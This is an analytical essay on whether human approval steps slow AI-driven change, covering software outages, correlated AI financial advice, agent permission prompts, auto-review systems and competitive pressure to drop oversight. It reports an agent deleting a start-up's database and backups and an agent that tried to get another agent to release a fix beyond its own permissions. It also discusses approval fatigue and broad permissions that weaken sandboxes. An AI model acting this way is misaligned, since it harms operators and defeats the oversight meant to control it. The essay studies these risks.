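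The largest software outage of 2026 so far followed the same pattern as Google's. On 12 November Microsoft's e-mail and Teams services failed for almost 24 hours. According to Woodruff's summary of Microsoft's first report, the company had released a faulty fix to its gateway servers in July, but it did no harm for over three months. Then Teams traffic moved onto servers it shared with e-mail while nearly 14% of their capacity was out of service. When American working hours brought peak demand, servers began to lock up, and the extra traffic overloaded the rest. Within two hours more than 80% had stopped responding. Returning to the previous version was no use because the fault was months old. Roda's *When nobody checks the work* gives a slightly different cause, a fault from an earlier capacity upgrade that a later network change exposed. Microsoft had not yet published its full report in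 late November, but it has ruled out AI agents as a cause.

The fault at Microsoft lay dormant for three months, far longer than any delay a human step would add, and the extra time did not help. Neither did the five months at CrowdStrike or the two weeks at Google. A dormant fault shows no symptoms until it triggers, and by then it has already spread everywhere.

AI does seem to affect these outages indirectly. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that AI is finding so many security flaws that technical staff are rushing out repairs, some of which cause new failures. More urgent repairs mean more changes like the one Cloudflare's engineers made on 5 December. Woodruff also cites a count of 63 significant outages at four large cloud companies since 2020, with 19 in 2026, up from an average of about seven a year before. The count can't show whether AI is responsible,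 and the people who keep it may miss fewer outages now.

When an AI agent acts alone, a single action can do damage before anyone can react. Woodruff describes a case in April 2026 in which an agent deleted a start-up's main database and all its backups in nine seconds.

### Approval rate and propagation rate

The approval rate is the number of changes people approve per day. The propagation rate is the number of people, machines or transactions an approved change reaches per minute. A human approval step lowers the approval rate but not the propagation rate, because the person's part ends when the change is released.

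The formula for the aggregate rate in the first section treats reach as a fixed number. For a change that spreads, it is better to work it out:

> Reach = the smaller of (everyone the change could affect) and (propagation rate × minutes until someone stops it)

Neither term contains the approval rate. On 5 December the propagation rate was so high that the first term applied after one minute. If the engineers had reversed the change in five minutes instead of 24, the errors would have ended sooner, but just as many websites would have failed.

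The approval rate does affect how often this happens. Suppose a company approves 20 changes a day and one in 5,000 can bring down its whole service. It will have such a failure about every 250 days. If AI agents raise the number to 200 a day and the share of bad changes stays the same, it will have one about every 25 days. Keeping people in charge of each change therefore prevents nine in ten of these failures. That is a large benefit if each failure is an hour-long outage, but a much smaller one if nobody can recover from the first. A developer that updates the model behind a popular AI assistant could likewise change its behaviour for every user on the same day, however long the update waited for approval.

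High propagation rates are usually deliberate. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both wanted to get defences to customers before attackers could strike, although Cloudflare now calls near-instant changes useful but rarely necessary. Speed also helps with repairs, and Cloudflare restored most of its traffic within six minutes of stopping the bad list. But CrowdStrike's correction could not reach computers that had already crashed. A fast channel is therefore more dangerous when the damaged machines cannot receive a fix. Both companies have since decided to release these changes in stages, which limits the propagation rate.

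### Changes that have to be made one at a time

Software spreads quickly because copying it takes almost no work. Other changes need new labour or materials each time. A flaw in a house design spreads only when someone builds another house, and the first may have started to leak by then. An employer that wants to replace half its staff has to find and train each new person. A law can bind everyone on the day it takes effect, but officials, firms and courts still have to read and apply it, and most people get some warning. AI might draft the law or the house plans in minutes without making these other steps much quicker.

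Even slow physical work can have sudden effects when it is done on a network. In April 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Modern Skies Summit* (2026) reported that replacing almost half the copper wires in the country's air traffic control system had taken a year. On 13 November the contractor L3Harris was moving one circuit from copper to fibre at a remote site. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, 17 of the 22 centres that control long-distance flights became unstable, according to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide, and flights did not resume until 8:15 p.m.

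Boggs (2026) reports in *What caused the FAA ground stop?* that officials first blamed a faulty router. L3Harris later said that two types of router were incompatible, that the move to fibre had made this worse and that a flood of messages had then overwhelmed the network. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, notes that years of testing had not revealed the problem and puts the number of cancelled flights at nearly 10,000. The FAA's backup communications did not help because, as Roda points out, they ran on the same network. Crews had replaced the cables one site at a time, but the fault could spread between sites without them.

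Staffing could lose its natural slowness in a similar way. A shop that trains 200 new people badly will probably see the first mistakes while most of the trainees are still learning. If it gives the work to 200 copies of one AI agent instead, a bad instruction can reach all of them at once.

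## How fast can change go when millions of people each act at their own pace?

One approved file with enormous reach caused the CrowdStrike outage. Many small changes can also add up to something unmanageable, even when every operator is slow and careful, because the total rate of change is each operator's pace multiplied by the number of operators. This gives reason to doubt the claim in Premise 3 that such a buildup won't happen because the number of operators does not cancel the delay.

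### From one operator to a hundred million

If each operator approves 20 AI-drafted actions a day, one at a time, and each action affects one person or firm, the formula for change per day reduces to 20 times the number of operators.

Some of those actions create work for an institution, such as a claim for a court to settle or a complaint for a regulator. Suppose one action in 1,000 does this, and the institution has 500 caseworkers who each settle 10 cases a day, or 5,000 in all. These figures are invented, but different ones would only change the point at which cases start to pile up.

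| Operators | Actions per day | Cases per day | Days of work for the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.02 | Almost none |
| 250,000 | 5 million | 5,000 | 1 |
| 1 million | 20 million | 20,000 | 4 |
| 100 million | 2 billion | 2 million | 400 |

A quarter of a million operators keep the caseworkers fully busy. With a million, 15,000 unsettled cases join the queue every working day. After a year, the backlog would take the institution three more years to clear, even though nobody has approved more than 20 actions a day. If a personal limit were the only way to prevent a backlog with a hundred million operators, each of them could approve only one action every 20 working days.

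A million operators would be a small share of the people who already use AI. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 16% of US employees used AI daily in their jobs in August 2026. That is about 25 million people in a workforce of roughly 160 million, so one in 25 of them would be enough. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that 17.8% of the world's working-age population, or roughly 900 million people, used AI in the first quarter. A hundred million operators would be about one in nine of them. Most of these users ask questions or request drafts and never approve an action that a court or regulator would notice. But daily use is highest in industries where actions do reach other people. Gallup found it at 44% in technology and 29% in finance, against 8% to 17% in most other industries.

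Unlike a court, an electricity grid cannot fall behind and keep working, because supply has to match demand from second to second. Continental Europe's grid has about 3,000 megawatts of fast reserve for sudden mismatches. A home car charger draws about 7 kilowatts, so some 430,000 cars that began charging at the same moment would use up the reserve. Fewer than one in 200 of the hundred million operators could cause this, each by approving one harmless action. Grids normally cope with millions of chargers and kettles because people switch them on at different times.

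### When everyone asks the same few models

When mistakes happen, and whether people make them together, can matter more than how many there are. Suppose a million operators approve 20 million actions a day and one in 1,000 is a mistake. If they err independently, they make about 20,000 mistakes a day, and the number rarely differs from that by more than 400. An institution can hire enough staff to handle that. If they instead all follow one AI model that advises them well on 999 days and badly on the thousandth, the average is still 20,000 a day, but all 20 million mistakes happen on one day.

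Real users fall somewhere in between, and the best attempts to work out where come from finance. Saurabh Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated AI agents that manage money for millions of clients. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) cites figures from the web-traffic firm StatCounter showing that one provider had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use in September 2026. Much of that use has nothing to do with money, but *AI Financial Advice* (2026) also found that people used ChatGPT more than any other model for financial advice.

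People who choose different providers may still get similar advice. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. They subtracted the part of each trade that responded to a gap between the price and the true value, and compared what was left. The leftovers were correlated, more strongly between more capable models, and two models from the same provider were not significantly more alike than two from different ones. When *N* traders have an average correlation of ρ, and each one's leftover has variance σ², the variance of their average is

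> σ² × [(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues found that averaging over any number of models would remove only about half the variance.

Kohli turned this into a count of how many investors are in effect deciding for themselves. The model attributes 40% of the variation in an agent's market view to the client's own circumstances and 60% to the AI. Two clients picked at random have a 66% chance of sharing a provider, in which case the AI's part is identical. Otherwise 48% of it is still common to both. The average correlation between two clients' views is therefore

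> 0.6 × (0.66 + 0.34 × 0.48) ≈ 0.49

For a large population, the effective number of independent investors is 1 divided by this correlation, or about two. Spreading clients evenly over very many providers would raise that number only to 3.5.

If a million investors each flip a coin to decide whether to buy or sell one share, the orders nearly cancel, and the typical imbalance is about 1,000 shares. If the correlation between any two investors' orders is 0.49, the typical imbalance is about 700,000 shares.

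In Kohli's simulation, however, shared opinions mostly moved money from one company's shares to another's rather than crashing the market. Market-wide selling came from automatic rules that cut a client's risk when prices became volatile or losses mounted, because these rules fired for many clients at once. The always-on agents' worst bouts of selling moved prices 1.47 to 1.90 times as far as those of an older kind of automated adviser, which held the same opinions but reviewed each client only once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. Varying the rules' settings, spreading trades over several days and adding an automatic brake on the agents' share of trading together cut the effect by 63%. Spreading clients across providers made almost no difference.

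Staggering also reduced crashes in the simulations in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), but much less when there were more traders. When the AI traders acted in step, a single headline led 400 of them to crash the market in every run under all but one of the settings. When each trader followed its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 crashed it in 13% of runs, but 600 still did so in 97%. The brokerage Robinhood already has about 150,000 accounts that AI agents trade on, although their owners don't all use the same model or trade the same share.

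These are simulations, and their designers chose how strongly trades move prices. Financial regulators take the possibility seriously but don't claim that it has happened. In April, the Bank of England's deputy governor Sarah Breeden wrote to the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risks could grow rapidly (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). By June, she was warning that AI agents which respond alike to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress" (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to simulate when such agents herd. Breeden also doubted that people could approve everything agents do in finance. If they can't, even the delay from waiting for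 each person to act would disappear.

### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Many people can act at once without any AI. Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors, and about 94% of its deposits were uninsured. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, it announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a $1.8 billion loss and planned to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Customers withdrew over $40 billion on Thursday, according to *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. The bank told supervisors it expected customers to withdraw over $100 billion more on Friday, and California's regulator closed it that morning.

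According to Coinspeaker's *SVB Customers Tried to Withdraw All of Bank's Deposits in Final Days*, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve official who led the review, testified that more than $42 billion had left the bank by Thursday evening. This is consistent with the review's rounder figure. GARP (2024), an association of risk managers, calculates that $42 billion was 24% of the bank's $175 billion in deposits. With the withdrawals expected on Friday, the total would have been about four-fifths of all deposits in two days.

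Human working pace did not prevent the bank run. Ten thousand companies moving $4 million each would account for all of Thursday's outflow, and each would need only one person to decide, log in and authorise a transfer. A limit of one transfer a day per customer would still have allowed the entire run. A cap on the bank's total withdrawals would have stopped it, but would have left some start-ups unable to pay their staff.

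Better judgement by each customer would not have helped either, since moving uninsured money out of a failing bank is sensible. If their finance chiefs had all asked an AI assistant, it would probably have advised each of them to do so. The Federal Reserve blames the speed of the run on social media and on a tight network of investors and firms that coordinated their withdrawals. CBS News' *Federal Reserve report blames Silicon Valley Bank execs — and itself* contrasts this run, which took hours, with those of 2008, which took days.

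Supervisors had issued a formal finding about the bank's interest-rate risk in November 2022 and planned to lower its rating, but the bank failed before they had finished. *Key Takeaways*, from the Federal Reserve's review, describes the Fed's supervision as "too deliberative". Supervisors had four months to act between the finding and the run, but less than two days once the run's trigger was public.

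### Limiting the boats and limiting the fish

Long before AI, fisheries managers had to choose between limiting each participant and limiting the total catch. The International Pacific Halibut Commission, a joint body of the United States and Canada, oversees the Pacific halibut fishery. In the 1980s, boats fished in short seasons until their combined catch reached a fixed limit for the year.

From 1979, Canada also limited the number of boats to 435. The United States set no limit, and by 1990 it had 4,270 boats landing halibut, according to IPHC (1993). More and better-equipped boats took the year's catch in less and less time. In the central Gulf of Alaska, the season shrank from 11 days in 1982 to two in 1993. Off Washington, Oregon and California, it went from 49 days to ten hours.

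Canada's cap on boats did not stop the race either. Its fishing season fell from 61 days in 1982 to 10 in 1990, and by then each boat could fish on at most six of those days. To land the same catch, a fleet of fixed size would have had to work six times as fast. Managers had limited how many people fished and for how long, but not how much each could catch in a day.

By the early 1990s, Alaska's boats were landing their whole limit of about 43 million pounds in a few days a year, according to EDF's *United States Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fixed Gear Individual Fishing Quota Program*. CFEC, the state commission that licenses Alaska's commercial fishing, notes that bad weather sometimes made the hectic openings dangerous for small boats.

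The cap on the total therefore determined how much halibut the boats caught in a year, but not how quickly they caught it. Managers slowed the fishing by dividing the total into individual shares, which their owners could catch when they liked. Canada did this in 1991, and its season grew to seven months. Alaska followed in 1995 with a season from 15 March to 15 November, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Season Dates for Fishing under the Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Program* (2008). Spread evenly over those eight months, 43 million pounds would come to about 175,000 pounds a day. IPHC's *1995 Annual Report* (1995) links the new programme to calmer fishing and better prices.

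Limiting each operator to 20 approvals is like limiting each boat's fishing days, because the total still grows with the number of operators. A total cap without shares would start a race, as it did in the halibut fleet. If an agency accepted only the first 5,000 AI-written filings each day, the fastest agents would take every place seconds after midnight, which would give careful operators a reason to rush. Giving each operator a share would end the race, but someone would have to set the shares and count the total. Officials can weigh halibut because boats have to bring it ashore, but there is no comparable way to count actions that millions of operators approve in thousands of different systems.

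### When many small changes are safer than one large one

When many people act separately, their mistakes can do less damage. If thousands of companies had each written their own rules for detecting attacks, some would have crashed their own computers, but on different days, and no single mistake would have stopped 8.5 million machines in a morning. The companies would probably have caught fewer attackers, too. A company that breaks its own system also knows whom to ask and can reverse the change without waiting for a supplier, and others can learn from the failure before they repeat it.

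Differences between people can also cancel out, as they did among the coin-flipping investors. In one test in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, the AI traders took on the characters of different investors, such as a long-term saver or a day trader. With these characters, the Chinese model DeepSeek answered "sell" after the bad headline 67% of the time, down from 100%, which is a real improvement but still a large share.

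Agreement can be useful. Ross and colleagues ran a simulated market in which AI models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value, because they all saw the same accurate signal and pushed the price towards it. The researchers then told every AI trader, through commentary, that the signal was 25% to 30% too high. In a market made up entirely of AI traders, the average pricing error was then five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Many similar decisions can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the information behind them is right, and an individual operator often can't easily tell.

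Mistakes can be harder to detect when changes are small. A household that gets one wrong bill may not complain, and if a thousand firms each make a slightly different mistake, no single complaint reveals a pattern, whereas the failure was obvious when CrowdStrike's customers went offline. Shared models also have an advantage over separate ones because a provider can correct a fault for all its users at once. The simulations track prices, not repairs, so estimates of how much easier small changes are to undo in practice rest largely on reasoning.

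### What a limit per person bounds

A limit on each operator is useful because it caps the damage that one careless or dishonest person can do in a day, however many other operators there are. A thief who takes over an account limited to 20 payments a day can make at most 20 payments that day.

A limit on each person's use limits the total only while the number of users stays the same. By Microsoft's figures, the share of working-age people using AI rose from 16.3% to 17.8% in one quarter, an increase of about 9%. If that growth continued, the number of users would double in roughly two years, and each person's allowance would have to halve to keep the total constant. People are unlikely to accept a smaller allowance because strangers have started using the same tool.

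A person's working pace limits how many actions they can approve in a day, but not when they approve them. Twenty approvals a day could mean one about every half hour, or all twenty in the five minutes after an alarming headline. In Kohli's model, clients consult their agents more often after large market moves, which matches how investors behave. People are most likely to act together when something has frightened them, which is also when a court, a bank or a grid has the least spare capacity.

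## What happens when one approval covers many actions?

The totals above assumed that twenty approvals a day lead to twenty actions. Premise 4, that an approval covers one action or a few, fitted the first coding agents fairly well because they stopped before almost every command. Cat Wu, who works on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, recalls that at its release in early 2025 she read every permission prompt "extremely carefully" and often refused. By July 2026 her colleague Thariq Shihipar could not remember pressing "allow" at all. Both spoke to Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*.

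### From a single command to a standing permission

Operators can loosen the human step by degrees.

| Form of approval | What one human decision covers | Example in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Each command | One command or file edit | Claude Code's default setting |
| A plan | Every step the agent takes to carry out the plan | Claude Code's plan mode |
| "Always allow" | Every later command of the same kind | Permission rules in Claude Code and Codex |
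| Rules or a second model | Everything that the rules or the model let through | Claude Code's auto mode, Codex's Auto-review |
| Review after the fact | No single action, because people read some of the work once it is done | Much of Anthropic's own code |

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026, including the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Devin, and Manus, a general-purpose agent that also does office work. Fifteen products request approval while they work, 16 let users decide in advance which folders or services the agent can reach, and 14 accept written rules, so most combine at least two of these controls. A single request to Claude Code, such as reorganising the code that logs users in, can trigger dozens of prompts. Clicking "always allow" stops some of them, but Wang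 and colleagues point out that these clicks only widen what an agent may do.

A permission can cover much more than it seems to. OpenAI's Codex normally works in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can edit files and run commands freely, and it asks for approval before acting outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". Such a command can run any program the agent has just written, so the permission covers almost anything. Approving a single command can have the same effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a routine-looking prompt to run a set-up script. A user who approves it authorises whatever the script contains.

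None of the products in the April survey relied on an AI model alone to judge whether an action was safe. Later that month OpenAI released Auto-review, which sends Codex's requests to a second agent instead of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar system. The agent needs no check to read files or to edit those in its own project, and a second model judges riskier actions. When a user switches to auto mode, Claude Code cancels blanket permissions like the "python" one.

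Office agents can work from a standing instruction. Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for the workplace chat service Slack, can watch a channel for bug reports, write a fix for each one and alert the engineer who last worked on that code. A user gives the instruction once, and the agent follows it for as long as the channel exists. Each fix still goes through review, but nobody has to start the work on it.

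### What people do with approval prompts

Users of Claude Code accept 93% of its permission prompts. Most of what the agent proposes is harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. OpenAI's reviewing agent approves even more, about 99% of the requests it receives. Still, the 93 prompts in every 100 that users accept only delay the work. Developers see that delay as waste, but the argument that human working pace limits how fast AI changes the world depends on it.

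Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that users remove the delay as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turn on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic interprets this as users switching from checking each action beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong.

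This may be just as good for catching mistakes, but it does less to slow the agent, which keeps working, like Wiener's machines, until somebody stops it. Half of Claude Code's turns end within about 45 seconds, so an operator who looks away for a minute will often come back to finished work. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and models have improved considerably since.

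People also supervise less closely when tasks are harder. They had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks that businesses gave to agents built on Anthropic's models, and in 67% of actions on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Nearly half of these actions were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent, so there is much less evidence about office work.

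Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The freedom developers gave their agents varied more between developers than between kinds of work.

That variation matters because the operators with the loosest controls are responsible for most of the actions. If nine operators each approve 60 actions a day by hand, and a tenth lets an agent take 10,000 a day without approval, the tenth accounts for 95% of the team's actions. You couldn't tell this from a typical operator's approval rate.

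The companies that make these tools have a commercial reason to stop them from pausing to ask the user. Cat Wu told Willison that users really dislike it when Claude Code finishes two parts of a five-part job and asks whether to continue. Her team is building tests to catch this behaviour.

### How much attention each action gets

How far an operator slows the agents depends on how many decisions the operator can make and how much each one covers:

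> Actions per day = the smaller of (what the agents can do) and (minutes available ÷ minutes per decision × actions per decision)

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, or about four hours each working day. Suppose an operator spends two of those hours on approvals and takes two minutes for each decision, which allows 60 decisions a day, and that the agents could take 6,000 actions a day. If each decision covers one action, the agents can take only 60. If it covers ten, they can take 600. If it covers 100, they can take all 6,000 while the operator still spends two minutes on each decision.

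OpenAI reports an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside the company, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. Under the older setting, the other 720 would each have stopped for a person. With Auto-review, the second agent refused only seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of those refusals and stopped for the user after the other three. The ratio varies with the kind of work and the settings.

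The table shows how long those 10,000 actions would take one after another if each action took the agent five seconds and each decision took a person 30 seconds. The five-second and 30-second figures are invented.

| Arrangement | Human decisions | Operator's time | Total time | Total time if the AI were ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 10,000 | 83 hours | 97 hours | 85 hours |
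| A person approves actions outside the sandbox | 720 | 6 hours | 20 hours | 7.4 hours |
| A second agent decides first | 3 | 1.5 minutes | 14 hours | 1.4 hours |

A much faster AI shortens the job by only an eighth if a person approves every action, but by nine-tenths if a second agent decides first. With the sandbox arrangement, the reduction is between these two. The operator's six hours in that arrangement are less than a third of the total today, but would be four-fifths of it with the faster AI.

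Three stops can delay the agent by more than a minute and a half, because it also waits for somebody to notice each one. A stop at two in the morning might delay it for a whole night. But someone who runs many agents at once loses little when one of them waits, as the Anthropic engineers' idle agents showed.

Approval fatigue shortens the time people spend on each decision. An operator who takes two seconds over each of the 720 prompts, instead of 30, finishes in 24 minutes instead of six hours. In both cases, the firm's records would show 720 requests, each approved by a human. To know whether the human step still slows anything, a firm would need to record how long people take to answer. The usage figures from Anthropic and OpenAI are counts of prompts, approvals and interruptions, so they cannot show this.

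Fatigue also leads people to give up on individual approvals. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user had let the agent act without asking. Such users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. A tool that turned tired approvals into a standing permission would make the faster pace permanent without anyone having deliberately chosen it.

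### Anthropic's code base

The number of changes to a program can rise quickly when people no longer approve each one, as it did at Anthropic. The company merged about 2,500 changes a day into the main version of its software in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September, according to a company post quoted by Willison (2026) in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*. The September figure is probably a peak rather than a monthly average, because the company's chart shows about 17,000 merges a day early that month and a high of 30,401 on 9 September. Some of the increase may come from dividing the same work into smaller changes, especially as the company moved to a new review system over the summer.

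Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, so 30,000 merges a day is 5.7 per employee, and 17,000 is 3.2. In May it had perhaps 3,700 employees, if it grew steadily, and merged about 0.7 changes a day per employee. Many employees do not write software, so the figures per engineer must be higher.

Anthropic has not published how many of these changes a person read. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, describes the review policy. People review regulated or critical code, and some entire code bases require human approval. AI agents review other changes and can approve them, and people later check a sample weighted towards the riskier ones. The company's internal version of Claude Tag merges more than half of all code.

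People could have read everything, but it would have taken a large part of the staff. At ten minutes each, reading 2,500 changes would take 52 people a full eight-hour day, and reading 30,000 would take 625 people, or more than one employee in nine. Ten minutes may be too short, since the company's workforce study found that agents produce far more text than engineers could read. Clinton writes that once most developers were running several agents, "the team could only move as quickly as humans could review code". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up with what Claude writes.

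Cat Wu told Willison that people on Anthropic's Claude Code team once reviewed everything. Over more than six months, the team stopped requiring human review for one set of files after another, each time once the automated reviewer was catching every issue in them. Code owners still have to approve changes to the core of the product. The team's general aim is a world where "humans don't need to be in the loop".

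The next bottleneck was the source control system, the software that stores the code and its history. Anthropic reports that it became the biggest constraint on development as merges per day grew more than tenfold. Engineers can remove this kind of limit. Seven people built a replacement, and the company completed the move in five months.

At the invented rate used earlier, one seriously harmful change in 5,000, 2,500 merges a day would produce a harmful change every two days, and 30,000 would produce six a day. Automated review may lower the rate. Anthropic estimates that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. But those bugs had passed the checks in place at the time, so the estimate does not show how many other bugs people were catching. Clinton also cites Intercom, which makes customer-service software and approves 19%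 of its proposed changes automatically. Its releases doubled while downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35%.

### Sorting actions by what they could break

Defenders of human approval can reply that people don't need to approve every action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "approval gate" that blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. The gate classifies actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do.

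Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million agent actions, and only 0.8%, or 80 in every 10,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An operator could spend five minutes on each of the 80 in under seven hours, about as long as the 720 sandbox prompts take at 30 seconds each. On these figures, reviewing only the irreversible actions would let people spend ten times as long on each decision for roughly the same total effort. Human review would still limit the pace of those 80, but the other 9,920 could go as fast as the agent can work.

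Whether that is safe depends on what "reversible" means. Cloudflare's engineers reversed their change on 5 December, but only after it had broken many customers' websites. An action can also become harder to undo when an agent builds forty others on top of it, as in the online shop's checkout. Claude judged each action separately, so the 0.8% leaves out harm that comes from a series of actions.

Agents can also pass work to one another. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that could investigate failures but could not release fixes. After a model upgrade, it messaged another agent that could write code and asked it to get the fix released. Human review caught the attempt. A firm that sorts actions by which agent takes them also has to consider what each agent can get others to do.

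### Capping consequential actions

A daily cap, which is a form of rate limit, works however many actions each approval covers. Huang and Zhou include rate limits and budget caps among the nested limits on the damage an agent can do. The electricity supplier in the first section lost its four-day correction window when each approval covered 40 corrections, because its ten operators then changed 60,000 bills a day. A cap of 1,500 bills a day would restore that window. Each approval would change 200 bills, so about eight approvals would use up the day's allowance, and the operators could spend the rest of the day checking the results.

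A cap limits the speed only of what it counts. A cap of 300 approvals a day would not have helped the supplier, because its operators were already giving 300 approvals when they changed 60,000 bills. The cap would have had to count bills. Claude Code's auto mode stops and turns to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, but this rule counts only refusals, so an agent whose actions all pass can keep working at any speed.

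A cap is also easier to remove than a shortage of reviewers. Doubling the number of careful reviewers takes months of hiring and training, while a manager who finds the cap inconvenient can double it by changing one setting.

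## Does competition push the human step out?

Making people approve what its AI does slows a firm down every day, and its rivals may skip that step. Premise 5 is that rivals do not drop the human step, or that dropping it does not win them enough business to matter.

### A game between two firms

Suppose two firms sell the same service, and each earns $10 million a year while people approve every action its AI takes. If only one firm drops the approval step, it works faster and more cheaply and takes $6 million of its rival's annual profit. It also has more accidents, which cost it $4 million a year in repairs and refunds. If both firms drop the step, neither takes profit from the other, and each loses $4 million a year to accidents.

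| Profit in $ million | B keeps the step | B drops the step |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the step | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 12 |
| A drops the step | A 12, B 4 | A 6, B 6 |

If B keeps the step, A earns 12 by dropping it instead of 10. If B drops it, A earns 6 by dropping it too, instead of 4. A therefore gains 2 by dropping the step whatever B does, and so does B. Both drop it and earn 6, although they would each have earned 10 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In this version, the incentive comes down to one subtraction:

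> Gain from dropping the step = profit at stake between the rivals − accident costs the firm itself pays

If accidents cost each firm 7 instead of 4, the gain from dropping the step would be −1, and both firms would keep it without any agreement. This calculation leaves out harm to other people unless somebody makes the firm pay for it.

The faster AI works, the more a firm speeds up by no longer waiting for people. Better AI probably also makes fewer mistakes, so removing the human step does less harm.

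Real firms compete year after year, so firm A could keep the human step for as long as firm B does. But A would have to know what B is doing, and B can loosen the step by approving work in batches without anyone outside noticing.

### The argument that agents win

Gwern Branwen made an early version of this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), a response to the proposal to build only "tool AIs", which give advice and leave people to act on it. Branwen applied Amdahl's law to trading programs and concluded that the better they get, the more a firm gains by removing the person who slows them down. The firm may even accept an AI that is worse in other ways to get the speed.

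Branwen also argued that people eventually stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From around 2007, by Branwen's account, teams increasingly won because the person on the opposing team had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking the wrong square. Branwen further argued that agents should become more capable than tools, because an AI that can choose its own data and experiments learns faster than one that can't. Branwen granted that law and the fear of disasters might slow or even stop the change, but thought "the pressure will always be there".

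AI companies now deliberately build their systems to act as agents because users want this and it makes business sense, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI.

### Share trading

Stock exchanges went through this change before AI agents existed. The New York Stock Exchange began routing some orders electronically in 1976, but people on its trading floor kept handling trades for decades. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), the exchange carried out 79.1% of the trading in its listed shares in January 2005 and took an average of 10.1 seconds to execute a small order. By October 2009 it had cut the time to 0.7 seconds, but its share of the trading had fallen to 25.1%. By that time, most estimates attributed half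 or more of US share trading to high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second.

Regulation also favoured automated exchanges. Under an SEC rule that took effect in 2007, an exchange could not fill an order at a worse price than one quoted on another exchange, unless a person had to respond to that quote. Exchanges that kept a person in each trade therefore lacked the protection that their automated rivals had.

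In March 2020 the New York Stock Exchange closed its trading floor for two months because of the pandemic, and trading continued without it. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2017 that Goldman Sachs had employed 600 traders on its New York share-trading desk in 2000 and had two left.

The first number in the game was very large in stock trading, because a customer can send an order to a different exchange at no cost and can measure the delay. Accidents did not bring people back into trading decisions either. Regulators responded with automatic limits to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices, and to Knight Capital's losses in 2012. Branwen found Knight's failure unsurprising, arguing that no high-frequency firm could involve many people in its decisions and stay profitable.

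### Targets in war

The best-documented case of AI proposing targets is Israel's war in Gaza. Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for *+972 Magazine*, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system that marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, and handling dozens a day. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database and said analysts examine each target independently.

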